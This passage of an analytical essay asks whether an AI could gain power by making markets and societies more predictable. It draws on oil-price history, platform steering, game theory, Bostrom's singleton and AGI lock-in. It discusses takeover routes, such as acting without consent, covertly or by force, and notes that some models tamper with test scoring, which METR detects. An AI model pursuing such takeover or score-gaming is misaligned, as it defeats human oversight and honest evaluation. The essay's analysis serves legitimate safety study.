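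McNally told Congress in *"Space Mountain" Pump Prices* (2012) that Arab producers' 1967 oil embargo caused no major price spike, partly because the United States pumped more oil to replace the lost supply. Texas ran out of spare capacity in March 1972, and when Arab producers imposed another embargo in 1973, the price roughly quadrupled within months. The loss of spare capacity explains only part of the difference, because Arab producers also cut production during the second embargo.

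### Stabilising supply or withholding it

Dvir and Rogoff agree that the Texas system made prices steadier, but they think monopolies caused much of the volatility before 1878 and after 1972. By their count, the price changed by an average of 39 per cent a year in 1861–77, 14 per cent in 1878–1972 and 22 per cent in 1973–2008. In both volatile periods, demand was growing very fast, first because of American industrialisation and later because of East Asia's, and somebody could restrict access to additional supplies of oil.

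Before 1878 the railways had that power. In 1877 their standard charge for carrying a barrel from the Pennsylvania oil fields to New York was $1.40, or 58 per cent of the price of the oil, although carrying it cost them at most about 40 cents. Independent producers began building the first long-distance pipeline in 1878, and Standard Oil responded by building its own, which could move a barrel for 12 to 20 cents. Standard now had a lot of capacity to fill and wanted to sell as much oil as possible, so it had little reason to hold back supply even though it was close to a monopoly in refining.

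A monopoly's motives matter a great deal because a producer with idle wells can use them to steady the price or leave them idle to keep it high. In the earlier arithmetic, if the producer left those wells idle after the accident, the industry would sell 5 per cent less oil at a price 67 per cent higher, and its revenue would rise by 59 per cent.

Dvir and Rogoff also found that price changes lasted longer in the two volatile periods, which matters more to a long-range planner than the size of the changes. If half of each shock fades within a year, the typical forecast error at any horizon is at most 1.15 times the error at one year. If shocks never fade, the error after 16 years is four times the error after one. Traders normally steady the price by storing oil when it is plentiful and selling it when it is scarce. But when they expect demand to keep growing faster than before, they store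 oil as it becomes scarce, which pushes the price up further.

The two accounts differ on what should have followed the Supreme Court's order to break up Standard Oil in 1911. McNally says that boom and bust returned. Dvir and Rogoff tested for breaks in volatility and found them at about 1878, 1934 and 1972, but not around 1911. This doesn't rule out McNally's view, because they used yearly prices, which could hide large swings within a year, and because Standard's share of refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent to less than two-thirds. But it makes it harder to credit Standard's monopoly with most of the price stability.

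Dvir and Rogoff's explanation fits the record somewhat better, because it accounts for monopolies that unsettled prices as well as controllers that steadied them. But control has changed hands only a few times, and other things changed at the same time. The quotas of the 1930s, for instance, began during a depression. The economist James Hamilton puts more weight on geology, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are Oil Prices So Volatile?* reports his observation that an early price spike ended when people found oil in new places.

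### Steering users instead of predicting them

A digital platform can influence demand more directly than Galbraith's advertisers could, by choosing what each user sees. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this influence. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the platform took some action f, such as changing how it ranks videos. With N users, the platform's performative power is

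P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how far apart two behaviours are and E is the average over chance. P is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause with any action open to it. An investigator can estimate a lower limit on P by testing one action, without having to decide which firms belong to the same market.

Suppose a platform replaces a prediction model φ with a new one, θ. Write R(φ, θ) for the new model's error on the way people behaved under the old model, and R(θ, θ) for its error on the way they behave once it is in use. Then

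R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The platform can reduce the first term by fitting past behaviour more closely (learning) and the second by changing people's behaviour so that the model's predictions come true more often (steering).

Suppose half of a video site's viewers will watch for 20 minutes tonight and half for 60, but the site can't tell which viewers are which. Its best single forecast is 40 minutes, which is wrong by 20 minutes for everybody. If playing the next video automatically keeps everyone watching for 60 minutes, a forecast of 60 is always right, even though the site has learned nothing new about its viewers. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a platform that rewards video makers for consistency, so that their audiences become easier to predict.

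A platform's power limits how much it can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce the prediction error by at most 4LP, where P is the platform's performative power and L is the most the error can change per unit change in behaviour. A platform with no performative power can therefore do no better than learn from past data, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat.

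In their model of a monopoly, users will spend no more on adapting to the platform than the extra value it gives them over the best alternative. A seller who makes £100 a month on one marketplace and could make £70 elsewhere would spend at most £30 a month on meeting the first marketplace's ranking rules. A monopoly has the most power over its users when it can treat each one differently. If two rivals offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce the power of both to zero, although they could regain it by colluding.

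Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in web search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024. For each search, the extension hid the results for about 40 milliseconds and either left them alone or rearranged them at random. It recorded the position of each click but never the search terms. The participants made 56,971 clicks. After removing unreliable clicks and those from each person's first few days, the researchers had 45,625, nearly all on Google.

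Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its share to about 16 per cent. The effect was largest in the 3.2 per cent of cases in which Google displayed a box of shopping results, where adding the box and advertisements and moving the top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent. Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so Google can make a page popular by ranking it first and then correctly predict its popularity.

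Google's original first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when they were placed there, which suggests that relevance still mattered to users. The experiment made small, random changes that people apparently didn't notice, so it couldn't measure how many would leave if Google's results became consistently worse. An earlier experiment on Bing, which the European Commission considered in its case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

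*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, notes that investigators can use the measure to assess both what a platform could do and what it has already done. The measure doesn't show whether steering makes people more predictable. A platform that earns money from attention might earn more by recommending addictive or surprising videos, even if that makes its audience harder to forecast.

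### Rivals and governments beyond the firm's reach

Companies and cartels that controlled the oil market have usually lost power to producers outside their control. After 1900, Standard Oil's competitors developed new fields in Texas and Oklahoma and sold fuel oil and petrol, while Standard concentrated on kerosene for lamps. These competitors were steadily gaining market share before the Supreme Court intervened, according to Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024). New oil from Alaska, the Gulf of Mexico and elsewhere later weakened OPEC in the same way, according to an account of McNally's book by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. An actor that dominated the whole world would have no such outside competitors.

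High prices also attract new producers, so a cartel that keeps the price up has to keep cutting its own output. Saudi Arabia did this almost alone in the early 1980s. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million in the summer of 1985, when it stopped holding back output, and within months the price had more than halved. McNally argues that Saudi Arabia refused to cut output alone in 2014 partly because Russia, Iran and Iraq would have taken its customers.

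Political support matters as much as spare wells. In a London Review of Books review of *Crude Volatility* (2017), Tim Barker points out that Oklahoma's governor needed soldiers to hold up the price in 1931, and argues that such political control is also fragile. The Texas quotas lasted for decades largely because they kept thousands of small, high-cost producers in business who had influence over politicians. A private monopoly usually has less political support. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. An American judge ruled the same year that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. When he chose the remedies in September 2025, he let Google keep Chrome but noted that AI chatbots had changed the market since the case began.

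The large firms that Galbraith described were secure for years, but not permanently. When he wrote, General Motors sold about half of all new cars in the United States, and it made a profit every year from 1922 to 1979. This gave it ample security to plan its next few models. But its large cars suited cheap petrol, and when petrol prices rose after 1973, nobody in Texas could hold them down. Japanese companies, which sold few cars in America in 1967, had about a fifth of the market by 1980. Chrysler needed government loan guarantees that year, and both General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025.

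Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest of the companies created by the 1911 break-up, did better. It lost most of its control of Middle Eastern oil within about a decade of Galbraith's book, when governments there took over their oil fields. It has spent half a century adapting to an oil price it can't set, but it is now part of ExxonMobil, which is still among the largest companies in the United States.

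## Whether reshaping the environment favours the more intelligent side

Texas regulators could steady the oil price because they already had authority over the wells. Their example poses a problem for the idea that an AI could gain power by making the world around it more predictable. Remaking a market or a society may require the AI to have power already. It may also require the AI to predict how people will respond to a new arrangement years later, which is the kind of foresight the arrangement was supposed to provide.

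### A horizon built in short steps

One answer to this circularity objection is that an agent can remake a society gradually, starting with a change that is within its present power and shows results within its present horizon. If the change works, the agent's surroundings become a little steadier and it can plan slightly further ahead. For example, a haulage firm that can foresee its costs only a year ahead might sign a three-year fuel contract. With steadier costs, it can borrow enough to build a depot, which lets it offer customers five-year contracts.

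Western Europe did something like this after the Second World War. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority, to make another war between the two countries materially impossible. He expected a united Europe to grow out of practical achievements and offered no blueprint for it. Six countries signed the coal and steel treaty in 1951 and a treaty for a common market in 1957. In 1930 nobody could have predicted with much confidence whether France and Germany would be at war within ten years, but by 1970 the prediction was easy. The treaties were only part of the reason, since American troops and fear of the Soviet Union also kept the peace.

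How far such a chain can go depends on whether the gains shrink from step to step. Suppose an agent can see one year ahead, and each step lengthens its horizon by 20 per cent. After 13 steps it can see more than ten years ahead. That takes 13 years if every step takes one year, but about 48 years if each step takes as long as the current horizon. If instead the first step adds 20 per cent, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, with each gain half the last, the horizon never reaches a year and a half.

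An agent that checks each step only within its present horizon will also miss harm that takes longer to appear, as can happen when people build behind a levee. The euro, launched in 1999, looked like a success for most of its first decade. Greece joined in 2001, and until 2008 its government could borrow at almost the same interest rate as Germany's. Investors took the low rates as a sign of safety while the debt grew, and the crisis began in late 2009.

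Other people can block an agent's attempt to reshape its environment by refusing to take part. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army, which ended the project.

The agent may also reach a point where every short step makes things worse, even though a longer plan would improve them. Barak and Edelman call a strategy "greedy" if each step makes progress on some measurable goal. The strategies they think only an AI chief executive could find aren't greedy. So an AI that avoids the circularity objection by taking short, checkable steps is using the kind of strategy that humans can also check and follow.

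### Engineers on both sides

Much redesign, such as planning a flood barrier or writing secure software, is engineering and therefore a short-horizon task. If humans have AI that is superhuman at such tasks, they can redesign their surroundings too.

Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful than other AIs in several key domains that an organisation using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They give two further reasons to doubt this. First, checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker. For example, physicists took a very long time to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. Second, it may be possible to extract useful short-term components from an AI that has long-term goals.

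They also suggest that humans with short-term AI could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A defender who removes a whole class of security flaws through this kind of redesign doesn't need to predict which of them an attacker would have used.

Under the shared-tools objection, Barak and Edelman's comparison can still hold, since an AI might still gain little over humans who have AI of their own. But long-range prediction no longer has a fixed limit, because both sides can extend how far ahead they can predict. Humans' protection then depends on having equally good tools and equal freedom to use them, since chaos no longer guarantees it.

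Differences between tools can be large. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

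If one side kept such a lead through a series of steps that each lengthened the horizon by 20 per cent, it would finish 18 steps while the other finished ten. It would then see about 27 times as far ahead as at the start, and the slower side about six times as far. Legislation and construction probably won't speed up as much as coding does, and the pilot covered only one task. But the lead in the pilot came from the model alone, so humans whose AI is a generation behind can't count on keeping up.

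Permission matters as well as speed. Somebody who wants to change a law or a railway gauge has to persuade legislators or railway companies, and people may trust a human-led organisation more readily than one run by an AI. That would give humans an advantage in any redesign that needs consent. An AI could act without consent, in secret or by force, but it would already need the means to do so, and the circularity objection applies again.

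The objection is weakest on what to build. Engineers can quickly test whether a new payment system works, but not whether adopting it will leave a country better off in 20 years. Choosing among redesigns is still long-term strategy, and neither side has shown that an AI would be much better at it than humans with good advice.

### An opponent who tosses a coin

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. If the opponent chooses heads with probability q, the matcher gains 2q − 1 on average by choosing heads and 1 − 2q by choosing tails. Both are zero when q is one half, so if the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the matcher gains nothing on average, however intelligent it is.

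People are bad at choosing randomly without a coin. At Bell Labs in the 1950s, the engineer David Hagelbarger built a simple machine that played a version of this game by looking for patterns in its opponent's past choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or about 53 per cent. Luck alone would produce a result that good less than once in a billion such series. Its opponents could have removed its advantage by tossing a coin for each choice. This defence fails only if the matcher can see the coin before choosing, as the rock-paper-scissors robot sees its opponent's hand.

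A player who can change a game's payoffs can gain without predicting the opponent's choices. If the matcher in matching pennies raises the payoff for matched heads from one point to a, the opponent's best response is to choose heads with probability 2/(a + 3), and the matcher then gains an average of (a − 1)/(a + 3) points per round.

| What the matcher does to the game | How often the opponent chooses tails | Matcher's average gain per round |
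|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 |
| Raises the stake on matched heads to 3 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Raises it to 9 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Makes heads impossible | 100% | 1 |

The opponent becomes easier to predict in each row even though the matcher has learned nothing about how the opponent thinks. Similarly, a customs service that can watch only one of two mountain roads can either study the smugglers' habits or close a road.

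Some changes in the payoffs don't make a perfect player any more predictable. Suppose a third party fines the opponent one point for each choice of heads. A perfect opponent still chooses heads half the time to keep the matcher guessing, while the matcher chooses tails three times in four to exploit the fine. The opponent loses half a point per round on average, counting the fine, but the matcher gains nothing. Once the fine exceeds two points, even winning on heads is worse for the opponent than losing on tails, so the opponent always chooses tails and the matcher always wins.

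People respond to incentives more than this theory implies. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play a similar game once. They raised one player's own prize for a particular outcome from 80 cents to $3.20. In theory that player should still have chosen each option half the time, but 96 per cent of the people in that role chose the option with the larger prize. So an agent may need smaller incentives to make people predictable than it would need for a perfect player.

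The opponent can change the game too, as when smugglers cut a new path after the customs service closes a road. If the opponent adds a third option as good as the other two, the matcher goes from breaking even to losing a third of a point per round on average.

Intelligence helps the matcher find a low-effort change that the other side can't easily undo, but the matcher also needs control over the stakes or the options. A government has that control over its roads, and a dominant company may have it over its suppliers, but a clever newcomer usually controls neither the stakes nor the options.

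### An actor with no rivals

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world with no opponents left. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

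Such an agency could end arms races, in which each side has to guess what the others are building. It would not have to control everything. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, while people pursue their own goals and hardly notice it. Anyone could then forecast the coarse outcome of who will be in charge in a century, but that century's music and science would be as hard to foresee as ever.

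An AI that has to defeat every rival to become a singleton can't use a singleton's powers to defeat them. But a singleton can also form without a conquest, and without the most intelligent party being in charge. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom suggests that another catastrophe could build support for something stronger. A singleton could also form through the spread of a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people had joined, it would be in everyone else's interest to join, much as each railway gained more from the standard gauge when its neighbours used it.

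Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. He expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

A singleton would also lose the correction that other countries provide. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can learn from more successful countries. Bostrom points out that none of this would help under a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger, which is close to Holling and Meffe's advice to preserve natural variation.

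### Institutions that could last a million years

Bostrom added that a singleton might be permanently stable. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, similarly claimed that advanced AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this one of the weakest parts of his case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

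Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work humans can, it would be technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need enough economic and military power to defend itself. They don't say that anyone will build one.

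Governments usually change course because leaders die, successors disagree with them, people rebel or another country invades. The argument is that the institution could remove each of these causes. Its AI officials need not age, and it could compare them with stored originals and replace any whose values had drifted. Later readers would dispute the meaning of a written constitution, so the institution could also store AI systems that understood the founders' intentions and restart them whenever a new kind of case came up. Loyal AI police and soldiers would prevent rebellion, and if the institution dominated the world, nobody could invade.

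Such long periods are conceivable because computers can copy and check digital records almost perfectly. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its founding values in different places and replaces any lost copies every year. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, so the values would almost certainly survive for a trillion years.

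That calculation assumes the failures are independent. If all the copies share a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ruining every copy, the chance of lasting a million years is only 37 per cent, even with a thousand copies.

The argument has exceptions. An alien civilisation could be strong enough to intervene, and the resources within reach will eventually run out. The institution might also choose to change its own values, if its founders allowed that. Most importantly, somebody has to know how to build AI that reliably pursues the intended goals, because otherwise the institution would preserve the wrong ones.

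Karnofsky mentions criticism of his views on lock-in from the blog Overcoming Bias. Its author, the economist Robin Hanson, has argued elsewhere that large, complex systems such as software and organisations tend to rot, because they accumulate adjustments to past conditions and become harder to change. Restoring the original version would remove those adjustments, but the original might not suit a world that had changed. The institution would also have to keep its surroundings steady, perhaps by restricting new technology. This is easier for an institution that controls the whole world than it was for Japan's Tokugawa rulers, who couldn't stop invention abroad.

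The argument also cannot be checked against history, because no institution has lasted close to a million years. The Catholic Church has changed a great deal in nearly 2,000 years, and a million years is 500 times as long. The mechanisms remove some familiar causes of change, so history may be a poor guide, but nobody knows what new causes would take their place.

If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, the advantage goes to whoever has enough power when the technology arrives. That could be an AI with its own goals, or a human dictator who has obedient AI but no special foresight.

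### What tests of long tasks measure

Evaluations of AI agents now include tasks that take people days. The best-known measure is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours can do about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, though it may finish them much faster. The time horizon is weak evidence of how close AI is to long-range strategy, because it doesn't measure how far ahead a model can predict.

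A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026.

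The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete can require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

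In 2022 Barak and Edelman predicted that training would get harder as tasks got longer. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than one attempt in 150 gets through 100 steps, so an AI that gets a reward only at the end would rarely get one. The recent results show that developers have overcome much of this difficulty on tasks where a computer can check the work.

Progress is less clear on tasks whose results can't be easily verified. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below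 the bar" for models a year ago.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models, including the successors of both, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

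These results fit Barak and Edelman's view that AI is strongest where somebody can grade the work soon. They are weak evidence about how capable AI will eventually become, because the models are improving fast. Even the open-ended tasks barely test the ability to reshape an environment, because a model that designs an evaluation or plans a project isn't trying to make a market or a government more predictable, and no rival is trying to stop it.

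METR's standard tests even discourage something close to reshaping. The tasks are self-contained and have fixed criteria for success. A model that makes a task easier by tampering with the scoring is cheating, so METR looks for such runs and may rescore them. That is the right policy for measuring software skill, but it means the scores don't measure a model's ability to change the rules of the test.

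Researchers could test reshaping by placing an agent in a simulated economy with rivals and letting it sign contracts, propose standards and buy suppliers. Independent forecasters would then predict prices at several lead times, with and without the agent present. If their forecasts stayed useful for longer when the agent was present, it would have lengthened the prediction horizon. Running the same test with a team of humans and their AI tools would show which side lengthened it more. The simulated rivals would have to respond as inventively as real ones. Otherwise, the agent might win by exploiting flaws in the simulation, just as the search for ways to prevent rain exploited flaws in GenCast.
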